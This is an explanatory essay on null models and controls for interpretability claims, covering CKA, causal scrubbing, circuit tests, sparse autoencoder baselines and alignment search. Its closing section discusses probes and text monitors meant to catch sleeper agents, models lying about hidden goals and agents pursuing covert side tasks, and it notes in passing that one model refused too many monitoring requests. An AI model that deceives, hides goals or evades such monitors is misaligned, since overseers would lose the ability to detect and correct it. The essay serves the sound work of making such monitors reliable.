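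*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025) replied that both patterns hold trivially in high dimensions. Its experiments found similar geometry for concepts that should not show it, and even when random vectors replaced the model's word vectors.

The simplex result arises because a handful of points in thousands of dimensions almost always form a simplex, just as three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in a plane.

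The second pattern can follow from how a researcher estimates a concept's vector. An idealized method takes the shortest vector p that is a weighted average of the words' vectors, with weights that add up to 1 and may be negative. This p has the same dot product, ‖p‖², with every word's vector. Suppose three random words have the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The vector for all three is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and the vector for the first two is (1/2, 1/2, 0). Subtracting the former from the latter gives (1/6, 1/6, −1/3), whose dot product with the vector for all three is 1/18 + 1/18 − 1/9 = 0. The same happens for any set of linearly independent vectors and any subset of it, even if the words are unrelated, such as "cat", "Tuesday" and "seventeen".

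This shows that these patterns are poor evidence for a geometry of concepts, not that models lack one. A test with more power would estimate the animal vector from some animal words and check whether the held-out animal words have the predicted dot product with it. Random sets of words of the same sizes would make a suitable null, because random words would share no direction for the test to detect.

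Even a real geometric pattern may not show how a network uses a direction. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that made a language model perform four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. Two other vectors each made the model perform their own task, but their sum made it perform an unrelated one. Neither result should happen if directions always corresponded to concepts and strength to the concepts' intensity.

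### How similar are two networks?

Researchers compare networks by giving them the same inputs and measuring how similar their activation matrices are. A common measure is linear CKA (centred kernel alignment):

‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where X and Y are the two matrices after subtracting each column's mean, and each norm is the root of the summed squares. It equals 1 for identical matrices and stays the same when either is rotated, so rotation can't serve as the null here. Shuffling the rows of one matrix can, because it pairs each input in one network with a random input in the other.

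Zero is the wrong baseline for CKA because unrelated networks can score well above it. If two unrelated networks each have d units with independent Gaussian activations, their CKA on n inputs averages about d/(n + d). With 1,000 inputs, that is 0.43 for 768 units and 0.80 for 4,096. Wider networks therefore get higher scores even when they are unrelated. The effect is usually smaller for real activations, which are concentrated in fewer directions. A row shuffle measures its size for the matrices being compared.

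*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) uses permutations to calibrate similarity scores. The Platonic representation hypothesis is that networks trained on different data, such as images and text, converge on a shared representation as they improve. After calibration, the convergence measured by global metrics like CKA largely disappeared, but agreement about which inputs are each other's nearest neighbours remained significant.

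Depth also inflates scores when a researcher compares every layer of one network with every layer of another and reports the best match, because deeper networks give more chances of a high score. The permutation test must then take the best match across layers in every shuffle too. It also requires exchangeable inputs, so ten captions of the same photograph should be shuffled as a group.

### Causal scrubbing

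The row shuffle tests a claimed mechanism when the researcher shuffles only some activations, and only between inputs that the mechanism treats alike. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* turns this into a general procedure. Geiger (2025) places causal scrubbing and several other interpretability methods within causal abstraction, the theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more complicated one.

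Suppose a network receives three numbers and must answer whether the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A represents whether the first number is greater than 3, component B does the same for the second, component D combines them, and component C is irrelevant. Take the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4):

- A's activation can move from one input to the other, because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3.
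- B's can't, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 isn't.
- D's can, because the correct answer is yes for both.
- C's activation can come from any input.

The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards. For each component that matters, it picks a random input with the same value according to the hypothesis, and then does the same for everything that feeds into that component. An activation in the final run may therefore combine information from many inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before.

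Redwood Research prefers to replace a component's activation with one from another input, rather than with zero or an average, because the component does produce such values. A zero may be unlike anything the later layers have processed, and it may trigger a backup component that hides the effect of the replacement. An activation from another input is a normal value for the component but carries the wrong information.

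The result needs a scale. Redwood Research uses the percentage of loss recovered:

(scrubbed loss − randomized loss) / (original loss − randomized loss) × 100

The randomized loss comes from shuffling the correct labels among the network's outputs. Shuffling keeps the network's confidence but breaks the connection between its answers and the correct ones. A scrubbed network scores 0 if its loss matches the randomized loss and 100 if it matches the original network's loss.

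This baseline is worse than an uninformed guess. Suppose a network always gives the right one of two equally common answers a probability of 0.9. Its loss is −ln 0.9, or 0.105. With shuffled labels, it gives the labelled answer a probability of only 0.1 half the time, and its average loss rises to 1.204. If scrubbing destroys all the relevant information, so that the network gives each answer a probability of 0.5, its loss is ln 2, or 0.693, and it still scores 46 per cent. The score therefore doesn't measure the share of the mechanism that a hypothesis explains, and researchers should report the score of an uninformed guess beside it.

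Causal scrubbing also reverses the usual logic of a null model, because the claim succeeds if randomizing makes no difference. A weak test therefore favours the claim, whereas in most tests it would produce false negatives. A hypothesis that permits few swaps is hard to refute, and one that treats every input as different permits none and scores 100 per cent. Redwood Research acknowledges that the test can't eliminate every incorrect hypothesis, since it checks only which inputs a component treats as equivalent. For example, the permitted swaps are the same if A is active when the first number is 3 or less and silent otherwise.

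## Random circuits, random dictionaries and over-flexible searches

A researcher can also leave the network, labels and activations unchanged and randomize the explanation. The researcher then tests whether the proposed explanation beats the null cases, which are other circuits in the same network or other dictionaries for the same activations. Many scores are hard to interpret without this comparison. For example, "Interpretability in the Wild" reports a faithfulness score of 0.2 for a circuit in GPT-2 small that identifies the indirect object of a sentence, but that score doesn't show whether an arbitrary circuit would have done as well.

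### Circuits made of random paths

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, compared six circuits with random ones. They treated a transformer as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs and whose edges carry the output of one node to a later one. A circuit is a subset of the edges. To draw a random circuit, they took random walks from the token embeddings to the output and added the edges along each path until the circuit reached a chosen size. Every random circuit therefore connects input to output, which a few edges chosen at random would rarely do.

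Two of the six circuits have known answers, because a compiler called Tracr had turned short programs into transformer weights. One program reverses a sequence and the other tracks the proportion of x's in it. Researchers had found the other four in trained networks:

- The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, for example by adding "ley" after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs".
- The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.
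- The indirect object circuit completes "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".
- The greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.

The induction and docstring circuits are in small attention-only transformers, and the last two are in GPT-2 small.

The sufficiency test checks whether a circuit is more faithful than at least 90 per cent of random circuits. Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits and applied a binomial test, which a circuit passes if it beats at least 96 of them. The rank formula happens to require the same number for p = 0.05 with 100 draws, but it tests whether the circuit ranks in roughly the top 5 per cent, while the binomial test checks whether it beats more than 90 per cent. With 10,000 draws, a circuit would need to beat about 9,050 to pass the binomial test and 9,501 to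 reach p = 0.05 by rank.

The induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits containing 30 per cent of the network's edges. The other two beat random circuits containing 90 per cent of the edges, which is less surprising than it sounds because even a random circuit that large can easily miss an edge the task needs. If a task needs 50 particular edges and a random circuit includes each with probability 0.9, it includes all 50 only about 0.5 per cent of the time. Shi and colleagues used this reasoning for a further check: if a circuit is solely responsible for the task, a random circuit should match its performance about as often as it contains the whole circuit. The induction circuit fitted this pattern better than the docstring circuit did.

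### The docstring circuit under two nulls

The partial necessity test checks whether removing a circuit harms the network's performance more than removing a random circuit of the same size. Shi and colleagues drew the random circuits in two ways.

| Random circuits drawn from | Induction | Indirect object | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rest of the network (the complement) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
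| The whole network | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The docstring circuit passes the test against random circuits drawn from its complement but fails against random circuits drawn from the whole model. These results are compatible because the two nulls test different claims. Passing the first test shows that the circuit's edges matter more than the edges outside it, since circuits from the complement share no edges with it. Passing the second would show that this particular set of edges does more damage than a random set that may include some of them.

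A report that the circuit "beats random circuits" would therefore be true or false depending on an unstated choice. On the smuggling argument, the circuit's failure could be a false negative. In a small network, a random circuit of the same size may contain several of the docstring edges. If each of those edges is essential, removing the random circuit does as much harm as removing the docstring circuit. But this defence works only if most of the docstring edges are essential, and another of Shi and colleagues' tests casts doubt on that.

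The method used to remove a circuit also affects how much damage the removal does. For the indirect object and greater-than circuits, Shi and colleagues replaced activations with those from a similar prompt that lacked the key information, such as one with different names. Replacing the entire network's activations did less damage than replacing only the circuit's. This is possible because replacing everything is equivalent to running the network on the other prompt, while replacing only the circuit mixes activations from two prompts. The same thing did not happen when they set activations to zero instead. They conclude that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

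### Passing by retaining the null

Three stricter tests compare a circuit with an ideal instead of with random circuits.

Equivalence requires the circuit and the full network to outperform each other about equally often, with the circuit doing better on 40 to 60 per cent of inputs. Independence requires that the network's performance on an input after the circuit is removed is unrelated to the full network's performance on that input. Shi and colleagues tested independence by permuting the scores.

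Minimality requires every edge in the circuit to matter. Testing this requires a reference set of useless edges, but nobody knows which edges in the circuit are useless. Shi and colleagues therefore added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges and measured the change in performance. They did this at least 1,000 times for each circuit, and counted an edge of the original circuit as unnecessary if the change from removing it was clearly not larger than 90 per cent of these reference changes.

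| Circuit | Inputs on which it beats the full network | Independence p-value | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled (both) | Same output as the network | 1.000 | Yes |
| Induction | 3% | 0.669 | Yes |
| Indirect object | 24% | 0.01 | No |
| Greater-than | 7% | 0.000 | No |
| Docstring | 10% | 0.01 | Reports conflict |

The compiled circuits behaved as expected, but none of the circuits from trained networks passed all three tests. About half of the greater-than circuit's edges and a fifth of the indirect object circuit's edges could be removed without much loss of faithfulness. Shi and colleagues report in their main results that the docstring circuit is minimal, but in their appendix they report that it is not and that fewer than half of its edges differ significantly from the random ones. If the appendix is right, the defence based on essential edges fails.

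The null hypothesis in Shi and colleagues' equivalence and independence tests is that the circuit is good, so a weak test is more likely to pass a bad circuit, as with causal scrubbing. They acknowledge that they did not measure the tests' Type II error.

That error can be large. Suppose a circuit beats the full network on only 30 per cent of inputs. With 20 inputs, the equivalence test rejects the null only if the circuit wins on at most 3 or at least 17, so this circuit would pass 89 per cent of the time. With 200 inputs, it would pass about 10 per cent of the time. The induction circuit's pass on independence may partly reflect low power, since its data set has only 40 text sequences. The Bonferroni correction usually makes a claim harder to establish, but it makes minimality easier to pass because stronger evidence is needed to classify any edge as unnecessary.

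A researcher could measure this error in the compiled networks by deleting an edge from a compiled circuit, or adding a few useless ones, and counting how often each test detects the change.

### A circuit for a meaningless rule

Shi and colleagues drew their comparison circuits at random, but the published circuits came from a search for good ones, and searching alone can produce a high rank. The best of 1,000 random circuits typically beats 99.9 per cent of all random circuits, so it would almost always pass a sufficiency test against random circuits of its own size. A directed search is far more powerful than random draws, and it has many circuits to choose from. A network with 1,000 nodes, for example, has about 10⁵⁷ possible sets of 30 nodes.

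Pruning is a search of this kind that looks for the smallest set of nodes that can perform a task while every other node stays fixed at zero or at its average value. It usually finds smaller circuits in transformers trained to have few nonzero weights than in other transformers, and people can often work out how these smaller circuits operate.

An attempt to replicate these findings included a rule that the network was unlikely to have learned. In the ordinary task, the network reads "when", a name and an action, and must continue with "he" or "she". In the meaningless task, the right continuation is "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes for the meaningless task. Its loss was below 0.05, so it typically gave the target word a probability of at least 95 per cent. The ordinary task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

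The real rule needed a third as many nodes as the meaningless one, so circuit size carries some information. But a researcher who had seen only the 30-node circuit and its low loss could have taken it as evidence that the network follows the meaningless rule. A single meaningless rule also doesn't provide a null distribution. If 20 such rules were built from random pairs of target words and the real rule had a smaller circuit than all of them, the p-value would be 1/21.

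Circuits for real tasks had problems too, because pruning changed what some components did. One attention head focused on the name in the original network but spread its attention evenly over all the words in the pruned circuit. The circuit still worked because its remaining nodes responded strongly only to names. Other nodes also changed roles, including one that responded to men's names in the full network but to women's names in the circuit.

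Another test used sentences with two names, where the right pronoun refers to the first person. All the sentences used for pruning paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached a low loss, but many of the resulting circuits had learned this shortcut and gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when both people had the same gender. The full network did not use the shortcut and gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on these sentences.

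One commenter on these results suspected that holding many nodes fixed at once lets a search choose removals whose side effects cancel out to produce the right answer. The proposed remedy is to vary which nodes outside the circuit are removed, choosing them at random or with an adversary that tries to break the circuit. The adversary needs limits, such as having to choose the same nodes for a whole batch of inputs, or it could break a faithful circuit by exploiting noise.

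The other objection concerned earlier findings that masking parts of a network with random weights can make it perform well on vision tasks. A commenter compared this to finding a usable screw among enough randomly shaped pieces of metal, which wouldn't prove that a screw's shape is no evidence of its purpose. The comparison is fair in that a successful search on random material doesn't show that real circuits are illusions, but such a success does make finding a working circuit weak evidence that the network was using it.

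### Dictionaries with random directions

An SAE's encoder determines how active each feature is, and its decoder holds the features' directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized one part at a time while training the rest on the same data:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random directions, while the encoder learns when to use them.
- The frozen encoder keeps its random weights, while the thresholds for activity and the decoder's directions are free to change.
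- The soft-frozen decoder can move its directions, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

These dictionaries all describe a trained network, unlike Heap and colleagues' SAEs on random networks. The main experiments used a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, an open language model, and dictionaries of 73,728 features with about 160 active at a time.

The best random baseline scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a normally trained SAE. Interpretability here means accuracy on a description test like the one Heap and colleagues used. On probing, which means predicting a concept from a single feature, the baseline scored 0.69 and the trained SAE 0.72. On causal editing, the baseline scored 0.73 and the trained SAE 0.72. The goal of an edit is to change one fact, such as making the model place Paris in Japan, without changing others, such as the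 language spoken there.

Each headline figure is the best result from any baseline on that measure, and no single baseline achieved them all. The 0.69 on probing came from the frozen decoder, whose random directions matched the covariance of the activations, and the 0.73 on editing came from the soft-frozen decoder. Korznikov and colleagues also compared trained SAEs with frozen ones 30 times on each of three measures, using three random seeds. The trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 on probing and 20 on editing. With three seeds, the remaining comparisons could easily have missed real differences, so it is more accurate to describe most of these results as close to those of trained SAEs than as equal to them.

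### Is a direction near its random start still random?

A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point r can be written as

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is a unit vector perpendicular to r. Training can choose u freely. The random part then accounts for 0.8², or 64 per cent, of the squared length, and the learned part for up to 36 per cent.

A soft-frozen direction can reach a cosine of 0.6 with almost any target. The activations have 2,304 dimensions, so two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, nearly 30 times smaller. A sum of features can get even closer to the target. If four features share the same target u but have unrelated starting points, their sum has a cosine of about 0.83 with u, because the random parts partly cancel.

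Korznikov and colleagues defend the baseline by calculating that the chance of a given true feature lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any of the 73,728 starting points is below 10⁻³¹⁵. A soft-frozen direction therefore almost certainly can't match a given feature that closely, but the calculation doesn't rule out a cosine of 0.6. They also observe that ordinary SAEs move little early in training. After 5 per cent of the training steps, one SAE already explained 80 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 86 per cent at the end, and most of its directions were still close to their starting points. This makes the baseline a reasonable model of a partly trained SAE rather than a random one.

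Their tests with tighter limits help settle the question. The table also includes the fully frozen decoder and encoder for comparison. All use evenly distributed random directions.

| SAE | Squared length free to be learned | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained normally | All | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Cosine at least 0.80 | 36% | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Cosine at least 0.90 | 19% | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
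| Cosine at least 0.95 | 10% | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Frozen decoder | None | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Frozen encoder | All | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Editing depends heavily on the part of the decoder that is free to change. The editing score averages success at changing the target fact with success at preserving the others, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. Measured from that baseline, the frozen decoder achieves 28 per cent of the normal SAE's gain. Freeing 10 per cent of the squared length raises that to 82 per cent. The soft-frozen decoder's success therefore does not show that random directions are good enough for editing. In a later layer of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.53, so the near-ties there are weak evidence about either kind of SAE.

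In probing, by contrast, the fully frozen decoder did slightly better than the soft-frozen ones, so freedom to adjust the directions brought no benefit. But probes use feature activations, which the encoder computes, and the encoder was still trained when the decoder was frozen. A null should randomize the part of the SAE that the measure depends on, so the frozen encoder is the more relevant null for probing. It achieved 62 per cent of the normal SAE's advantage over guessing. The same reasoning applies to interpretability scores, where only about 30 per cent of the frozen encoder's features scored above 0.7.

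When Korznikov and colleagues repeated the probing with five features per concept, the best frozen SAE still came within 3 to 8 per cent of the trained one. This addresses the possible objection that testing one feature at a time is unfair because SAEs represent concepts with groups of features. They also argue that single features are the natural unit to test, since researchers usually label and steer features individually. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

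The true features of real networks are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at once. When every direction was equally common, three of four SAE designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. One matched only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the directions and the others 7 to 9 per cent, mainly the most common ones.

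This is direct evidence that a dictionary can reconstruct well and still have the wrong features. The artificial directions were active independently of each other, unlike concepts in real text. But TopK also recovered features best on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, which includes correlations, and the other designs again reconstructed well but recovered features poorly.

### Aligning any algorithm with any network

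A search becomes even more powerful when the researcher can choose how to read the activations. Because the part of an activation that an interchange intervention should swap may not be a set of neurons, distributed alignment search trains an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites the activation in new coordinates. The researcher swaps one or more of these coordinates, reverses the map and lets the network finish its computation. Training adjusts the map so that the network's answers after these swaps match those of a proposed algorithm. The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of held-out swaps that produce the answer the algorithm predicts.

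In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer.
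4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof works because such a map can act as a lookup table. Since no two inputs share an activation, the map can identify the input and write the algorithm's intermediate value into one coordinate. After a swap, the map's inverse can send the new combination of coordinates to an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The map then computes the algorithm, and the network only turns the final activation into an answer.

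The theorem shows that a perfect map exists but doesn't show that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn such maps for Pythia models, using sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". An intermediate variable in the proposed algorithm records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA, and the answer depends on this variable. Non-linear maps reached 100 per cent accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. The theorem doesn't cover these models because they violate its fifth condition, so the result is separate evidence that the method can succeed where the algorithm is absent.

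Limiting the map to linear functions changes the result because a rotation can't store a separate entry for each input, so it depends on directions that the network already uses consistently. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, an eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own.

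The kind of map can also change conclusions about where a computation happens. In a small network trained to compare pairs of vectors, linear maps worked much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, but non-linear maps worked almost perfectly in all of these layers.

If researchers allow only linear maps, they may miss mechanisms that the network represents in other ways, but if they allow any map, every algorithm passes the test. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose a restriction between these extremes, and compare the problem to the unresolved dispute over how powerful a probe should be.

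How much a search misses by using only linear maps depends on how often networks use non-linear representations. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do use them, but *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly. If that continues to hold, linear maps are a sensible default for language models, though researchers who use only linear maps are unlikely to find exceptions.

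Testing generalization is another partial safeguard. The maps worked on new sentences but failed on sentences with names that were not in the training data, so they had learned about particular names instead of the order of any two names. Splitting the data by sentence missed this problem, which splitting it by name would have exposed.

### Linear maps can mislead too

The linear limit gives weaker protection than it first seemed to. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) aligned a language model with a grammar rule that English lacks, in which the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural. Under this rule, "The man next to the counter is" would be correct, but so would "The woman next to the counter are".

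The trick needs only two unrelated directions. One separates the inputs by gender, and the other changes the verb when something pushes the activation along it. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a man's sentence has a gender value of −1 and a woman's has +1, and that both have a number value of −1, which produces a singular verb. An alignment map can use these two coordinates:

u = gender, v = number − gender

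The man's sentence has u = −1 and v = 0, and the woman's has u = 1 and v = −2. Putting the woman's u into the man's sentence gives u = 1 and v = 0, which converts back to number = v + u = 1, so the verb becomes plural. The map created this connection between gender and the verb. The model never uses gender this way, even though the swap seems to show that gender controls the verb.

The map here is linear. Sutter and colleagues proved that such maps exist whenever the two directions separate the inputs and outputs clearly enough, and that a similar result holds for pure rotations under stricter conditions. In their experiments, they allowed a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of two coordinates. That addition was enough to find strong effects for the invented rule in Pythia-1B.

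They also tested a more plausible claim, that Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers using a variable for carrying the one. For example, 27 + 64 is 91 with a carry, so giving the model the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 should change its answer to 81. Rotations alone had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded. Its two directions looked like those in the grammar example, with one separating the inputs and a perpendicular one changing the answer. For genuine subject-verb agreement, however, the two directions could align.

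In a further check, removing the two-dimensional space that the map had found lowered accuracy on addition from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Removing a random two-dimensional space instead left accuracy at 99.12 per cent on average over ten draws, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The first result is about 2.5 standard deviations below the random average, but with ten draws the rank formula can't give a p-value below 1/11. Other components may also compensate for the loss. The test makes it unlikely that addition relies mainly on this space, but doesn't rule out that the model uses it.

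### Giving the null the same search

These cases support the rule that the null must go through the same search that produced the claim, including any training, pruning or choice among settings. Otherwise the test compares the best of many attempts with a single attempt.

| Claim | Matched null | What a tie would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning found the network's circuit for a rule | Prune the same network for meaningless rules | Pruning can build equally good circuits for rules the network doesn't follow |
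| An SAE's learned directions explain its score | Train the SAE again with random directions frozen | The score doesn't depend on learning the directions |
| Training gave the network an algorithm | Train the same kind of map on networks with random weights | The map can succeed without anything the network learned |
| The network follows this algorithm, not another | Train the same kind of map on the trained network with meaningless algorithms | The map can create the required connections |

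Random networks and meaningless rules are not interchangeable as nulls. A trained model may contain directions for gender and verb number that a random network lacks, so a map for the invented grammar rule could beat random networks by a wide margin and still be wrong. Testing meaningless rules on the trained network keeps everything it has learned, so they are the better comparison for claims about which rule the network follows. Some rules are harder to fit than others, so a meaningless rule should have as many possible answers as the real one and use words that are about as common.

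Testing on new data doesn't replace this comparison. It can expose a map that has memorized names, but a flexible search can still find a connection that works on every new sentence even though the network never uses it. For example, the invented grammar rule still worked on held-out sentences.

The matched search can take a long time. Each of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs took about 12 hours to train on one GPU, so training the 20 random SAEs needed for a p-value of 1/21 would take about ten days. If researchers spent weeks or months finding a circuit by hand, they can't repeat that search for every null case. They can instead run an automated search on the real rule and the meaningless ones, and check whether it finds the same circuit for the real rule as the manual search did.

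## Controls for claims about deception, truth and test awareness

Researchers want to turn claims about deception and test awareness into monitors. With a badly chosen null model, they could approve a monitor that can't detect lies (a false positive), and its users may then drop other safeguards. They could also discard a monitor that works (a false negative). Good alternatives to these monitors may be scarce, because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much better than earlier Claude models, and gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team is working on tools that inspect activations directly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits remain unclear.

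### What the two errors cost

Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all candidate lie detectors work. On a standard set of transcripts, useless detectors score 60 on average and working ones 75, with a standard deviation of 5 in both groups. A developer certifies every detector that scores above a threshold t. The threshold with the lowest expected cost is

t = 67.5 + (5²/15) × ln k

where 67.5 is midway between the two averages, 15 is the gap between them, and k is the cost of certifying a useless detector divided by the cost of discarding a working one.

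| k | Threshold | Useless detectors certified | Working detectors discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 71.3 | 1.2% | 23.2% |
| 1/10 | 63.7 | 23.2% | 1.2% |

A k of 10 might suit a monitor that would replace human review. A k of 1/10 might suit an extra alarm on top of existing ones, where accepting a useless detector wastes some staff time but discarding a working one could let sabotage go undetected. The threshold also depends on the proportion of candidates that are useless. If nine in ten are, it rises to about 71.2 even when the two errors are equally bad.

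These thresholds are right only if useless detectors average 60. Suppose they reach 60 because the lies in the test set share a topic, but a researcher assumes that they only guess and average 50. With the same spread and a 5 per cent significance level, the researcher certifies every detector that scores above 58.2, which includes 64 per cent of the useless ones, and no choice of k makes up for the wrong average.

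### Finding truth without labels

An early method looked for truth instead of deception. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without telling it which answers are true:

1. Answer each question with both "Yes" and "No", and record the activations for each answer.
2. Normalize the "Yes" activations and the "No" activations separately, so that the probe can't simply detect which word the answer used.
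3. Train a probe to turn the activations into p⁺ and p⁻, the probabilities that the "Yes" and "No" answers are true.
4. Choose the probe that minimizes (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)², averaged over the questions.

The first term rewards consistency, since exactly one of the two answers should be true. The second rewards confidence, since a probe could otherwise satisfy the first term by outputting 0.5 every time.

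Truth satisfies both conditions, but so does every other yes-or-no property of the questions. Suppose a probe gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 whenever the question mentions an animal, and the reverse when it doesn't. The probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is zero. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proved that such a probe exists for any binary feature. It also proved that any CCS probe can be turned into one for an arbitrary classification with the same loss. The loss stays the same because swapping p⁺ and p⁻ on any set of questions leaves both of its terms unchanged.

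The loss therefore can't serve as a test statistic for knowledge. The theorems don't show that training will find these other probes, but experiments in the same paper showed that CCS sometimes finds features other than knowledge. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains why normalization is not enough. Normalization removes the most prominent difference between the two answers, their wording, but the next most prominent difference need not be knowledge.

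Accuracy on questions with known answers is a better statistic, but it also needs a suitable null. Popular opinion matches the truth on easy questions, so a probe that detects popular opinion would score well on them. To rule out this possibility, a researcher needs questions that most people get wrong but the model can answer correctly.

In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues used probes to detect sleeper agents, models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears in the prompt. Because the trigger is visible in the text, a probe could succeed by detecting the trigger rather than any intention to misbehave. Training may also have made the trigger so prominent in the activations that many directions separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. Testing random directions as a control shows how easy this separation is, and training probes on unrelated pairs, such as true and false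 answers about geography, shows whether the content of the training pairs matters.

### Deception probes and text classifiers

Even a probe trained on labelled lies can learn something that merely accompanies lying. *Caught in the Act* (2025) trained linear probes on six models and compared them with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which rated the text of each argument for deception. To check for correlated features, it also repeatedly trained a probe and removed its direction from the activations, counting how many directions predict the label. It then used gradients to trace which information contributes to the classification.

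Neither check is a null model for this claim, because neither includes cases where the correlated feature is present without deception. If the deceptive arguments were more emotional than the honest ones, the first check would count directions for emotion. Honest arguments written in an emotional style would have been a more direct control.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes and found that the choice of system prompt explained 70.6 per cent of the variance in their performance. Choosing the single best probe improved the AUROC, which measures how well a probe ranks deceptive cases above honest ones, by only 0.032. Choosing a probe for each type of deception after seeing the results improved it by 0.108.

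Some of the larger gain may come from selecting the best of many noisy scores. For example, if 100 equally good probes had AUROCs that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.04, the best would be about 0.10 above the average. The matching null would select the best probe on half of the data and score it on the other half. The paper partly addresses this by reporting that targeted probes often beat the baseline on synthetic data when the type of deception was known in advance.

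In *Telling FIBS*, the largest of these studies so far, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect statements that a model believes to be false, so that they wouldn't have to judge intent. Their training set has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, with equal numbers of true and false cases. They controlled for length and number of messages, and mixed in lies written by other models so that a probe couldn't use authorship as a shortcut.

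The probes were tested on agents given an ordinary task and, in some runs, a hidden side task. The main comparison was with language models that read a transcript of the agents' actions.

| Test | Runs | Best probe (AUROC) | Best text monitor (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | 700 | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| BashArena | 3,140 | 98.0% | 97.6% |

Since guessing scores 50 per cent, reading the text accounts for nearly all of the probes' success. The probes are still useful because they need far less compute than the text monitors. But these results provide little evidence about whether activations reveal anything that the text doesn't.

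The text monitors could also have been stronger. Hollinsworth and colleagues left out commercial models such as Opus 5.5, which refused too many requests, and didn't give the monitors the agent's system prompt or reasoning. The agent knew about its side task, so its activations could carry information the monitors lacked. A probe that only detected this knowledge would have failed, because the negative cases include steps the agent took before starting on the side task. But knowing the side task makes it easier to recognize the steps that serve it, so a text monitor with the agent's full instructions would be a fairer null.

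Their other main test controls for the text. Two models deny having the same hidden goal, in transcripts with the same structure. The denial is a lie only for the model that was trained to have that goal. Someone reading the text could only guess which denial was the lie, but the probe separated the two with an AUROC of 99.5 per cent, catching 94 per cent of the lies with 3 per cent false alarms.

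The probe may instead respond to how familiar the goal is to the model, since only one model was trained to pursue it. Hollinsworth and colleagues often score a probe by the difference between its outputs for "Yes" and "No" answers, which cancels any effect of familiarity that is the same for both answers. A stricter null would be a model trained on just as much text about the goal, but with the goal described as someone else's.

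The result also illustrates a false negative. Cooney and colleagues (2026) had tested probes on models with hidden goals in the same setting and found them ineffective. A developer who accepted that finding would have given up on a method that worked with more varied training data and more flexible probes.

### Steering against test awareness

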